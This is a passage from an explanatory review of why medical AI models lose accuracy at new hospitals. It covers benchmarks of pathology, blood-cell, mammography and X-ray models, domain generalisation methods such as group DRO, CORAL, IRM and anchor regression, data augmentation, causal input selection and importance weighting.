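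Models look less fragile in studies that vary the stain on purpose. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* is the sarcoma study from the previous section, in which a ResNet50-based classifier lost accuracy on a different brand of scanner. It reports encouraging robustness for three foundation models (UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN), particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* tested many models that predict a genetic feature of bowel cancer from slides with the standard pink and purple stain. Weak staining tended to cause only modest losses, but some models showed the opposite pattern, and a model's accuracy only partly predicted its robustness.

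### Blood cells under four microscopes

A model can score almost perfectly on the dataset used to train it and far worse on others. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) froze 15 networks, including blood-cell models from 2024 and 2025, tissue-slide models, and general image models. They fitted linear probes to recognise five types of white blood cell in one dataset of 10,298 images, then tested them on three other datasets. They measured macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of each cell type that a model finds with the share of its answers for that type that are right, then averages over the types.

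| Network | Pretraining images | Same dataset | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | Blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| RedDino | Blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B | Everyday photographs | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| Phikon | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
| ResNet-18 | None | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.255 | 0.096 |

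All 15 pretrained networks scored at least 0.98 on the first dataset, but their scores fell by between 34% and 72% on the others. DinoBloom-L scored highest on the first dataset and ranked tenth of 15 on MLL23. It did somewhat better on MLL23 with larger images, the size its developers intended, but RedDino still outperformed it. Part of the gap between datasets may exist because the test on the first one was too easy. Sharma and Tapadiva had to split that dataset by image, so cells from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets.

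Even so, pretraining helped. ResNet-18, which was trained only on the labelled cells, did worse than all 15 pretrained networks on MLL23 and Raabin, though it beat ten of them on Matek. It was also the weakest on data from the same source as its training data, so a better-trained network without pretraining might have narrowed the gap.

DinoBloom's pretraining included images from all three outside datasets, but its classifiers still failed on them. Pretraining on a laboratory's unlabelled images therefore does not guarantee that a classifier fitted to data from elsewhere will work on that laboratory's images. DinoBloom-B and DinoBloom-L identified only 16% to 20% of the lymphocytes in images from outside the classifiers' training data and mistook the rest for neutrophils, another type of white blood cell. DINOv2-B, which was pretrained on ordinary photographs, identified 82%.

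Sharma and Tapadiva could not reproduce the failure by artificially changing the stain colours. The largest effect they measured was a shift in the features' averages. This shift is enough to cause errors in a linear probe, just as a creatinine assay that reads too high causes errors in any other logistic regression that uses it.

The networks' confidence was also unreliable on the other datasets. On the dataset they were trained on, their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points. On the others, the gap was 35 points, as when a model is 90% confident but right only 55% of the time. Adjusting the confidence with more data from the training dataset reduced the gap only to 32 points.

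### Fifteen models for mammograms

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for breast imaging, using data on patients from 12 countries. The researchers froze 15 models and fitted a linear probe for each of three tasks. They trained the probes on Vietnamese data to predict the radiologist's BI-RADS grade (which rises from 1 to 5 with the suspicion of cancer), on American data to grade breast density, and on Australian data to detect cancer. They then tested the probes on the other datasets that had suitable labels.

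These are average AUROCs on the outside datasets.

| Model | Pretraining | BI-RADS | Density | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammo-FM | Mammograms with reports | 0.688 | 0.846 | 0.714 |
| MaMA | Mammograms with text | 0.646 | 0.865 | 0.718 |
| DINOv3 | General images | 0.635 | 0.848 | 0.677 |
| DINOv3-EMBED | The same, then American mammograms | 0.601 | 0.853 | 0.626 |
| RAD-DINO | Radiology images | 0.588 | 0.845 | 0.565 |

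On average, the AUROC fell by 0.092 from the training source to the outside datasets for both BI-RADS and density. For cancer it rose by 0.017, which is hard to interpret because the datasets define cancer differently and some include many more obvious cases than others.

Training on more medical images did not reliably help. When the researchers continued DINOv3's pretraining on mammograms from a single American dataset, it got worse at two tasks and barely changed at the third. The two best models had learned from mammograms paired with text. Text may steer the features towards what radiologists write about and away from differences between machines that nobody mentions. MaMA's training text came partly from tables that recorded breast density, and its lead was clearest on density. Both leading models had also seen the American dataset in pretraining, and it was one of the outside tests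 for two of the tasks, so their lead may be slightly inflated.

When Nguyen and colleagues plotted the features of five models, the images grouped by dataset, even for the models that transferred best. This agrees with the Virchow2 result, since features can carry traces of their source and still support a diagnosis.

The benchmark compares foundation models only with one another and includes no network trained from scratch, so it doesn't show whether foundation models are less fragile than ordinary networks. Their scores for cancer are also low compared with the AUROC of 0.95 for Mia, the commercial system tested in Scotland, though the women and the definition of cancer were different. A linear probe on frozen features tests the features, and a finished product would normally involve more training.

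### Better results on new hospitals' images

Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, directly compared a pretrained model with ordinary networks at outlining polyps, breast tumours or skin lesions. They took the smallest version of DINOv2, which had been pretrained on 142 million everyday images, and trained adjustments amounting to 2.7% of its weights. The ordinary networks were two versions of U-Net, the standard network for outlining, trained from scratch on the same labelled images. The table gives Dice scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

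| Test images | Better of the two U-Nets | Adapted DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps, training source (Kvasir) | 0.880 | 0.888 |
| Polyps, training source (CVC-ClinicDB) | 0.883 | 0.868 |
| Polyps, new source (CVC-ColonDB) | 0.738 | 0.769 |
| Polyps, new source (ETIS) | 0.632 | 0.698 |
| Breast, training source (BUSI) | 0.824 | 0.803 |
| Breast, new source (BrEaST) | 0.655 | 0.713 |
| Breast, new source (BUS-UCLM) | 0.632 | 0.705 |

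The pretrained model had no consistent advantage on data from its own source but led on all eight outside datasets, or effectively seven, since one duplicates images from another. On two of the three skin datasets, its lead was about as small as the difference Kutlusan and Li once saw between two runs of the same model, so most of the evidence for its advantage comes from the polyp and breast results.

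The comparisons between DINOv2 and the U-Nets are good evidence that pretraining reduces the drop in score on unfamiliar images. On the BUS-UCLM breast images, DINOv2 scored about 0.10 lower than on images like its training data, while the better U-Net scored about 0.19 lower. A drop of 0.10 is still considerable, and average scores don't show how often a model misses a lesion completely. DINOv2 outlined nothing in ten of the 380 CVC-ColonDB images, although every image contained a polyp. One U-Net did this once and the other never did.

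Chest X-rays show a smaller gain in the same direction. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) compared two small networks of the same design, one trained on labelled photographs and the other on unlabelled chest X-rays. They fitted linear probes on the NIH films and tested them on CheXpert, a dataset collected elsewhere. The AUROC was 0.82 for the network trained on photographs and 0.87 for the one trained on X-rays. When they also retrained the last part of each network, the scores were 0.85 and 0.88. They don't report how much the scores vary between runs, so the difference of 0.03 could be due to chance.

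The same study trained networks to match an X-ray to its report, then tested them on an outside collection of 6,800 entries. The right report was among the top ten about 0.2% of the time, close to the 0.15% expected by chance. The networks had hardly learned the task even on their own source, where they scored only about 0.25% with a pool of 15,000 entries, so the low outside score is not good evidence of a collapse under shift. Duplicate reports also made the test too strict, because picking an identical report counted as a mistake. More relevant here, a simple probe could recover an image's source from the frozen features, although the sources were folder names rather than confirmed hospitals. The method that removed this information most thoroughly also reduced diagnostic accuracy the most.

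Some of the most favourable evidence comes from a task in which the patient's own measurements limit the network's mistakes. An MRI scanner collects signals from which a computer calculates the image. Collecting fewer signals shortens the scan but leaves gaps in the data. *Enabling Ultra-Fast Cardiovascular Imaging Across Heterogeneous Clinical Environments* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents CardioMM, a model that fills these gaps in heart scans. It alternates between cleaning up the image with a network and correcting the result to agree with the signals the scanner did collect. A classifier has no comparable step that corrects its answer against the patient's measurements.

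Wang and colleagues tested CardioMM on 321 people at four centres that had supplied no training data. They measured, in decibels, how closely its images matched those from complete scans. CardioMM did best at every centre. At a European centre it scored 32.28 decibels, 0.57 above the next best model, which corresponds to about 12% less squared error. A smaller network trained on the same data did worse at new centres than the conventional method, which uses no AI.

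CardioMM also receives a text description of the scan, including the scanner and its settings. Knowledge of the scanner can lead models to learn shortcuts, as earlier sections described, but here it helps the network interpret the signals correctly. At the training hospitals, the model scored 37.94 with the text, and a version without it scored 37.26.

The developers ran these tests themselves, and errors that are small on average can still matter for a single patient. In 355 people from all the centres, the share of blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat differed by an average of only 0.6 percentage points between scans with an eighth of the data and complete scans. But for about one person in 20, the difference was more than roughly seven points.

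### Health records and the wording of a question

A foundation model for health records takes in a patient's history as a sequence of codes and is pretrained to predict the next code. That code depends on the hospital as well as the disease. After a fever, one hospital may order a blood culture while another orders nothing. A code that never appeared in pretraining also has no learned meaning, which is a problem when hospitals code the same treatment differently. In the kidney-injury study from the first section, six hospitals coded the same antibiotic in six ways.

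A language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, could get around that problem because its input can be the antibiotic's name. But the same facts can be written in many ways, which creates a new problem. The program splits text into words and pieces of words, and a misspelt drug name splits into different pieces from the correct one. It then calculates a probability for each possible continuation. Suppose it gives "go to the emergency department" a probability of 55% and "wait until morning" 45%. If a few typing errors lower the log odds of the first option by 0.3, its probability falls to 48%, and waiting becomes the likelier advice. If the first option had started at 95%, the same errors would lower it only to 93%. The share of answers that change therefore depends heavily on how many close decisions a test contains.

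Researchers can measure a language model's fragility by changing a question's spelling or tone and comparing the answers. They also have to ask the original question twice, because many models choose their words partly at random. If 6% of answers change when the question stays the same and 9% change when it contains typing errors, the errors account for only about three percentage points. Doctors should also check that the rewording hasn't changed the medical content, because muddled spelling from someone who normally writes well can be a sign of a stroke.

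A harder test replaces the correct option in an exam question with "none of the other answers". A model that had only learned which phrases go together would tend to pick another familiar option. But a lower score does not prove that the model had learned only this, because the new question is more difficult for anyone. Answering it requires ruling out every other option instead of recognising the right one.

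None of these tests would detect an answer that is wrong only for a particular place or patient. For example, a language model's recommendation of an urgent MRI scan may be good advice at a large hospital, but a patient at a rural clinic three hours from the nearest scanner may need treatment first. This kind of error is the text version of a concept shift. The question can be word for word the same in both places, so the error comes from what the question leaves out.

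## Can training make a model work in hospitals it has never seen?

Pretraining reduces the loss of performance at a new hospital but rarely removes it. Developers who have labelled records from several hospitals can also try *domain generalisation*, which uses the differences between those hospitals to work out what may differ at the next one. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure in any hospital. Patients who receive them also die more often, but how much more depends on how readily doctors prescribe them. Comparing records from hospitals with different prescribing habits could show that the drugs' link to death varies between hospitals while their effect on blood pressure stays the same.

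Ordinary training makes no use of these differences. If hospital e supplies nₑ of the n training patients, and Rₑ is the model's average error there, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model that minimises

sum over hospitals e of (nₑ / n) · Rₑ

A clue therefore stays in the model whenever it helps on average, even if it misleads at one of the hospitals.

### Three other objectives

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the error at the worst training hospital instead:

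minimise over models [ max over hospitals e of Rₑ ]

Suppose hospital A supplies 9,000 patients and hospital B supplies 1,000. One model has an error rate of 10% at A and 30% at B, and another has 14% at A and 16% at B. Ordinary training selects the first model because its pooled error is 12%, compared with 14.2% for the second. Group DRO selects the second because it minimizes the error at the worst-performing hospital, which is 16% for that model and 30% for the first.

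Group DRO protects a new hospital whose patients are a mixture of hospital A's and hospital B's, because the model's error there will be a weighted average of its errors at A and B. It guarantees nothing for a scanner that neither hospital owns. The error at B may also be high only because B's patients are hard to predict or its labels were carelessly assigned. Group DRO then reduces accuracy at A while trying to correct errors at B that no model could avoid.

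*Correlation alignment* (CORAL) works on a network's internal features. As *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) explains, CORAL compares the covariances of these features, which measure how much they vary and how they vary together, and adds a penalty when the hospitals differ:

average error + λ · (differences in covariance between hospitals)

λ sets the strength of CORAL's penalty on features that vary differently between hospitals. The penalty discourages features that reflect one hospital's scanner, since these usually vary differently elsewhere. But the method assumes that useful features have the same distribution everywhere, which is false when disease rates differ. Suppose a perfect feature is 1 in every sick patient and 0 in every healthy one. If 40% of patients are sick at hospital A and 10% at hospital B, the feature's variance is 0.24 at A and 0.09 at B.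 CORAL penalises this difference, and the network can reduce the penalty by weakening the feature, even though it identifies disease perfectly.

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) looks for features on which a single final classifier is the best possible one at every training hospital. If Φ is the part of the network that calculates the features and w is the classifier, the objective is

minimise the sum of Rₑ(w, Φ), provided that no other classifier w′ would have a lower error on Φ at any hospital e

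Suppose a lung shadow multiplies the odds of death by 5 at hospitals A and B, while a portable film multiplies them by 6 at A and by 2 at B. No single weight for the portable film is best at both hospitals, so invariant risk minimisation (IRM) should drop it and keep the shadow. In practice, developers turn the requirement that the same weights be best at every hospital into a penalty, which is easier to minimise but can leave the model relying partly on the portable film.

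Invariant risk minimization (IRM) assumes that P(Y|Φ), the risk given the features, can be the same at every hospital. Under label shift it can't, because the same shadow means a higher risk where the disease is more common, so the best classifier differs between hospitals. Even a model that ignores its inputs and predicts the average risk for everyone would break the condition, because the average differs from hospital to hospital.

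### Millions of patients, three hospitals

All three methods use the training hospitals to learn what varies between hospitals, so adding patients from the same hospitals can't make up for a lack of variety among them. If a clue is reliable at 80% of hospitals, there is a 51% chance that it is reliable at all three of a developer's training hospitals. It will then look stable no matter how many patients those hospitals supply. With 20 training hospitals, the chance that it is reliable at all of them is about 1%.

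Differences between hospitals can also cancel out. Suppose two clues add 1 and 3 to the log odds at the first hospital, 2 and 2 at the second, and 3 and 1 at the third. A feature present only in patients with both clues adds 4 at all three hospitals, so it looks stable. If each clue adds 1 at a fourth hospital, the feature adds only 2 there.

Stronger assumptions can reduce the number of hospitals required. Zhu and colleagues' correction for background factors needs at least three groups of patients enrolled differently. In the simulations where an uncorrected model did far worse than guessing, the correction raised the AUROC to 0.883 in one setting and 0.825 in the other. Applying the same correction to a randomly chosen factor did not help, so the gain came from finding what had varied. However, the simulations supplied the underlying variables, which real records would not do.

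### Tests on intensive care and chest X-rays

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary training with seven alternatives in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. One task was to predict hospital deaths among 30,680 intensive-care patients in eICU, an American hospital database. They trained models on patients from the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested them on patients from the South. The other tasks used chest X-rays, with two American collections for training and a Spanish one for testing. The table gives the AUROC in the new region or country, averaged over five repetitions.

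| Training method | Death in intensive care | Eight X-ray labels | Pneumonia alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.718 |
| Group DRO | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.725 |
| CORAL | 0.870 | 0.855 | 0.756 |
| IRM | 0.870 | 0.857 | 0.711 |
| Ordinary, on data from the new place | 0.852 | 0.894 | 0.841 |

The intensive-care test could hardly have shown a benefit, because moving between regions caused no drop in performance to correct. The regions in eICU differ in patients, protocols and equipment, according to *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025). Yet a model trained on the other three regions did at least as well in the South as one trained on Southern patients, probably because those regions supplied 18,007 patients and the South only 10,827. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the penalties, the AUROC in the South fell.

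Training on Spanish X-rays raised the AUROC for pneumonia from 0.718 to 0.841. CORAL closed about a third of that gap, but its lead of 0.038 over ordinary training was smaller than the standard deviation between repetitions of ordinary training, which was 0.053. CORAL had no lead on the eight labels together. With only two training collections, a feature that agreed in both by chance would have looked stable.

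The methods did no better on tissue slides. In *WILDS*, which includes the lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals, CORAL, IRM and group DRO generally failed to improve on ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues cite results in which CORAL and IRM were each more than 10 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training on these slides. *WILDS* attributes the lack of improvement partly to some of the methods being designed for easier problems. CORAL was meant for cases where unlabelled data from the new place are available, and group DRO for cases where every group appears in the training data.

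Researchers can test a model on later years at the same hospital instead of on a different hospital. *Wild-Time* (2022) treats successive periods in MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, as if they were different hospitals, and sets up group DRO, CORAL and IRM to predict death and readmission. Guo and others evaluated such methods under changes over time in 2022, and Londschien and colleagues list that evaluation among the studies with mixed or negative results. Data from earlier years can show that a relationship has been drifting, but they include nothing about a drug introduced later.

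### Where gains did appear

Zhang and colleagues tested when the methods help by adding a shortcut to the intensive-care data, an input that copied the outcome with deliberate errors. It was right for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions, but for only 10% in the South. A model trained the ordinary way relied on this input and had an AUROC of 0.305 in the South, much worse than guessing. The best of the seven alternative methods raised the AUROC to 0.400, but this improvement is of no practical use, because a model that never received the extra input scored 0.879.

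The choice of validation patients mattered more than the training objective. Developers train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one that does best on validation data. In the results above, those data came from the training regions, where the shortcut worked. When the researchers instead used validation data from a separate group of hospitals, where the planted input was right half the time, ordinary training's score rose from 0.305 to 0.678, higher than any special method had scored with the original validation data. IRM reached 0.733 with the new data.

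Greater variety among the training regions also helped. In another experiment, the researchers altered patients' recorded weight so that it was linked to death, with an average strength of 1 across the training regions and −1 in the South. When the strength in the training regions ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.388. When it ranged from 0 to 2, the AUROC was 0.556. The average was still 1, but one region now had no link, so a model that relied on the link made larger errors there. With the wider range, group DRO scored 0.614, and a method that also penalises unequal errors between regions scored 0.655.

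Planted shortcuts are much cruder than real ones, so these experiments show how the methods behave rather than how much a hospital would gain.

### Anchor regression on nine databases

Londschien and colleagues found small gains on real differences between hospitals with *anchor regression*, which adds a penalty to ordinary least squares. An *anchor* is a recorded variable that marks a source of differences, such as which database a patient came from. If the error is the true value minus the prediction, the method minimises

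sum over databases e of [ sum of squared errors in e + (γ − 1) · nₑ · (average error in e)² ]

Positive and negative errors cancel in the average, so the extra term is large only when predictions for a database are too high or too low on average. With γ = 1, the term disappears. With γ = 5, a database of 1,000 patients whose values the model underestimates by 0.1 on average adds 4 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 40 to the total. Training can reduce this amount by making the model rely less on inputs that shift a database's average prediction away from the true average.

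Unlike IRM, anchor regression does not require the relationship between inputs and outcome to be the same in every database. For linear models with shifts of a certain form, it provably minimises the worst error over new hospitals that differ in the same ways as the training ones, but by more. A larger γ protects against larger differences. The researchers also built a version with boosted trees, which has no such guarantee.

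They applied both versions to 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases from the United States, Europe and China. The models predicted kidney injury, circulatory failure, and future levels of creatinine and lactate. They trained the models on six of the databases, leaving out whichever of the six they were testing on. They used the other three only for testing, including one from a Chinese children's hospital and one of patients with suspected infections.

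For creatinine, the penalty reduced the squared error of boosted trees by about 1% on four of the databases and about 3% at the children's hospital. To judge whether 1% matters, the researchers calculated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. For some databases, the penalty roughly doubled that number. At the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the outside model, whether or not it was trained with the penalty, so the 3% gain was worth little.

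These figures are also the best the method could have achieved, because they depend on choosing the right γ. A developer can choose γ by leaving out one training database at a time, but this usually gave values between 1 and 4, which were too small for the most unusual databases. Some of the benefit may not come from separating stable from unstable relations. In the linear models, the best γ fell about tenfold whenever the researchers made the ordinary penalty on large coefficients ten times as strong, which suggests that the two penalties partly have the same effect. The gains also persisted when the anchors were diagnosis codes assigned at the end of a stay, which violates an assumption of the theory. The researchers interpret this as robustness.

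### Does another hospital's data always help?

Data from more hospitals improve ordinary training too. For five of the six main databases, Londschien and colleagues found that outside data helped as much as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the database and the task. For creatinine and lactate at the children's hospital, data from hundreds of thousands of mostly adult patients helped only as much as data from about 100 local children, so the similarity of the patients can matter more than their number. The researchers also cite a rule from earlier work by Burger and others that quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data.

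Adding a hospital to the training data can also make a model worse, especially when that hospital's disease rate differs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients at hospital A are sick, and a finding appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. A patient with the finding has a 47% chance of being sick. The developer then adds 1,000 patients from hospital B, where 500 are sick and the finding is just as accurate, so the chance there is 89%.

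If the model can't distinguish the two hospitals, it learns the pooled risk of 77%, which is wrong for both. If it can, it learns the right risk for each, but its predictions depend on identifying the hospital. It may therefore predict 89% for patients whose risk is 47% at a third hospital with A's disease rate and B's brand of scanner. The pneumonia networks trained by Zech's team may have failed in this second way. They did worse in Indiana when the two training hospitals had very different pneumonia rates, although chance could explain the difference.

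A developer can sample or weight the training patients so that the same share of each hospital's patients are sick. The hospital alone then no longer predicts the disease, so the model is less likely to rely on it. The odds formula for label shift can afterwards correct the predicted risks for the actual disease rate. Balancing the rates does not help if something local still marks each hospital's sick patients, such as X-rays taken with a portable machine.

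Differences in record-keeping can cause similar problems. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) compares patients with and without an injury, and attributes a model's AUROC mainly to differences in which values were missing from the two groups' records. The model had learned how each group was measured rather than who was at risk.

### Simulating hospitals that are missing

If a developer can't get images from the right variety of hospitals, they can imitate that variety by altering the training images they have, which researchers call *data augmentation*. For example, they can multiply the brightness of each film by a random number between 0.7 and 1.3. This makes absolute brightness a poor clue to the diagnosis, but the ratio of a shadow's brightness to that of the tissue around it stays the same. Each film is altered differently every time it is used in training, so the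 network has to rely on features that stay the same.

Random noise has a simple effect in a linear model. If the prediction is w·x and each input x receives independent noise with variance σ², then on average

squared error with noise = squared error without noise + σ²w²

Adding noise during training acts as a penalty on large weights, and the penalty is larger for a network that depends on one fragile pattern of pixels than for one that combines many signs.

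In *Noise Injection*, Mai and Hall (2025) tested training with added noise on networks that distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. They trained the networks on only 509 X-rays from a Spanish network of hospitals and tested them on 849 from the United States and Germany. The noise included random changes to every pixel, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the brightness range, and black or white specks on 5% of the pixels. These are the average AUROCs over 31 runs.

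| Training | Spanish test films | Outside test films |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 0.886 | 0.827 |
| With noise | 0.858 | 0.879 |

The gain of 0.052 on outside films is larger than most of the gains from special objectives on real data. But the network lost 0.028 on Spanish films, where the share of COVID-19 films it recognised fell from 77.8% to 72.5%. The researchers emphasise the smaller gap between the two tests, which can be misleading because a model can narrow the gap by getting worse on the Spanish films. In the outside data, every COVID-19 film came from a different collection than the pneumonia films, so the test may partly measure differences between collections.

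When Mai and Hall trained on COVID-19 and pneumonia films from unrelated hospital networks, adding noise still helped, but a large gap remained. Specks and graininess cannot hide differences in how two hospitals position patients or process films, so a model can still use those differences as a shortcut.

Stain differences are easier to imitate, because their physics is known. The usual stain for tissue slides combines a purple dye, haematoxylin, with a pink one, eosin. The darkness of a pixel on a logarithmic scale, called its *optical density*, is roughly the sum of the two dyes' contributions:

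optical density = (amount of haematoxylin) · (its colour) + (amount of eosin) · (its colour)

If a layer of dye lets through half the light, twice as much dye lets through a quarter, so doubling the dye doubles the optical density. *Stain normalisation* uses this relationship to estimate the two dye colours on each slide, calculate the amount of each dye in every pixel, and redraw the slide in the colours and strength of a reference slide. *Stain augmentation* instead varies the amounts of dye at random during training, to expose the network to the kind of variation found between laboratories.

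Normalisation can remove signs of disease along with differences in staining. The nuclei of cancer cells often take up more haematoxylin, so a slide full of tumour may be darker because of the tumour itself. If the program scales every slide to the same average darkness, that tumour will look paler than it should. Augmentation lets training determine more of how much colour should matter, but it helps only if the random changes cover the way the new laboratory's slides look. Filiot's team built on the same idea when they retrained a pathology model to ignore differences in stain and scanner.

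SynthSeg, a program that outlines structures in brain MRI scans, takes simulation further by training only on simulated images. Fluid is dark in one common type of MRI scan and bright in another, and a network trained on one type usually fails on the other. SynthSeg's developers started with outlines of brain structures. For each training image, they gave every structure a random brightness, then added noise, blur, distortions and uneven lighting, and varied the resolution. Many of the images don't look like real scans. Because the brightness is random, the network can't learn that fluid is dark and has to use shape and position instead.

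Training on simulated images with randomised contrast works for outlining structures because developers generate each image from an outline, which guarantees that the outline is correct. Nobody can yet generate a tissue slide from a diagnosis, since that would require knowing everything the disease does to the tissue. Randomising the contrast also removes any information in the brightness. That matters little for outlining a structure, but brightness could be the only sign of a subtle lesion. Simulation is therefore safest when developers know how the unwanted variation arises and that it leaves the diagnosis unchanged. Blurring a chest X-ray until the thin rim of air that indicates a collapsed lung disappears, while keeping the label "collapsed lung", would train the network to rely on other features of the image.

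### Should a model use only causes?

For tables of patient data, a simpler proposal is to choose the inputs by hand and keep only those that cause the outcome. According to causal theory, the probability of an outcome given all of its direct causes stays the same when anything else in the system changes. A model that uses only those causes therefore has the smallest possible worst-case error if the inputs can change without limit.

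Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks, 14 of them from the TableShift benchmark. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the inputs into causes, possible causes and effects. For diabetes, they counted sex, education, marital status and past smoking as causes. A second set added possible causes, such as obesity, which diabetes treatment can also worsen. High blood pressure and heart disease counted as effects. They then trained many kinds of model on each set.

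In every task, models given all the inputs were more accurate than models restricted to causes of the outcome, both on the original group and on the new one, and their accuracy fell no more between groups. Adding effects of the outcome to the causes also improved accuracy on new groups. IRM and related methods did about as well as ordinary models restricted to causes or possible causes.

The medical part of this evidence is weaker than the count of 16 suggests. For predicting death in intensive care, the strict set kept five of 7,491 inputs, so the comparison was partly between a model that had plenty of information and one that had almost none. The comparison also measured accuracy. On the sepsis and childhood lead tasks, almost every method in TableShift had matched the accuracy of a program that always answers "no", so those two tasks can show little about which inputs transfer better.

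Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that the inputs labelled as causes did not behave like causes. In the three datasets where using all inputs had the largest advantage over using only causes, many of the labelled causes had the largest changes in their relation to the outcome, while many other inputs were stable. Either the labels were wrong or something unrecorded affected both the input and the outcome. This explains the result, but the advice to use only causes remains hard to follow because a hospital would face the same uncertainty when selecting them. Nastl and Hardt likewise say that their findings do not contradict the theory but show that its assumptions rarely hold in such data.

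The two sides agree that the size of the change matters. Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome of the form

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is a cause, r is an input with an unstable link, and s is the strength of that link. They trained with s = 1 and found that using both inputs was better when s stayed at 1, but worse when it reversed to −1. The point where the advantage switches is easy to calculate if a and b are 1 and the inputs and noise are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The model with both inputs then has a mean squared error of 1 + (1 − s)² at the new hospital, and the model with only the cause has 1 + s².

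| Strength of the unstable link at the new hospital | Error with both inputs | Error with the cause only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

Dropping the unstable input helps at a new hospital only if the input's link to the outcome is less than half as strong there. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives an invented lung-cancer example in which the link weakens by that much, and a model with causal constraints does worse on the original population but better on a new one. Ordinary differences between hospitals may often be too small for dropping the input to help.

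Restricting a model to causes of the outcome would be especially harmful to accuracy in diagnosis, because it would discard symptoms and test results, which are effects of the disease and still rank patients well when only prevalence changes. When many causes are available, the restriction may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* predicted length of stay in one set of hospital data, where all the available inputs explained 76.1% of the variance and 21 causally selected ones explained 74.5%. This result doesn't show whether the restriction helps at another hospital.

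Asking whether an input's link to the outcome will change is therefore more useful than asking whether the input causes the outcome. Zhang and colleagues resampled the eICU patients so that men died far more often than women in the training regions and far less often in the South. With ordinary training, the model had an AUROC of 0.652 in the South when it received patients' sex and 0.766 when it didn't. Withholding sex helped much more than any of the special objectives, though the researchers knew in advance that its link to death would reverse.

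Removing an input because it looks unstable can backfire. Many developers discard the pattern of which tests doctors ordered and when, because it reflects local habits. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues trained models on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on weekend admissions, when testing habits differ. Models that ignored the pattern predicted deaths less accurately and transferred less well. The best model was a network that learned to predict which tests would come next and when, along with the risk of death. However, the change from weekdays to weekends within the same hospital is mild, and the pattern could still mislead a model used in a hospital that tests everyone on admission.

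## Can a model be corrected with data from the new hospital?

Without data from a new hospital, developers have to guess how it will differ from the hospitals they trained on. Once a particular hospital plans to use a model, they can adjust the model using that hospital's own data, an approach called domain adaptation. How much they can correct depends mainly on whether the data include outcomes, also called *labels*. Scans and blood results are available on the first day, but finding out which patients die within a year requires a year of follow-up, and confirming a diagnosis may require a biopsy.

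### Weighting old patients to resemble new ones

If only the mix of patients has changed, developers can retrain the model with *importance weighting*, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits to Shimodaira (2000). The new hospital needs to supply patients' records but no outcomes. *Stratified Learning* (2021) gives the weight of a training patient with record x as

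w(x) = (how common x is at the new hospital) / (how common x is in the training data)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 training patients are under 65 and 100 are older, while half of the new hospital's patients are older. Each younger training patient gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and each older one a weight of 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The two groups then count equally in training.

With dozens of inputs, nobody can count how common each record is. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* instead trains a classifier to guess which hospital a patient comes from. If c(x) is the predicted probability that record x comes from the new hospital, then

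w(x) = [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] × (number of old patients / number of new patients)

If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of patients from both hospitals, a training patient given an 80% probability of coming from the new hospital gets a weight of 4.

Importance weighting fails when the two hospitals' patients barely overlap, because a few training patients then have to represent many. Statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example it is 360, so the 1,000 weighted patients provide about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. If only 10 of the training patients were older, each would have a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be 40. If none were older, weighting could not help. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* included two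 scenarios with completely separate populations. In these, the weights of the original patients added up to almost zero, which left the model with little more than the new population's data.

*Stratified Learning* warns that the variance of the weighted error can rise sharply with the number of inputs. One reason is that hundreds of inputs usually include some local code that identifies the hospital, so the classifier's predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1 for every patient and the weights become extreme. An AUROC near 1 for this classifier is therefore a warning that the weights may be extreme.

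Reweighting the training data may change little, even with good weights. A model that already predicts the right risk for every kind of patient doesn't need it, so the method mainly helps models that are too simple to fit all patients at once.

### Corrections from the model's own outputs

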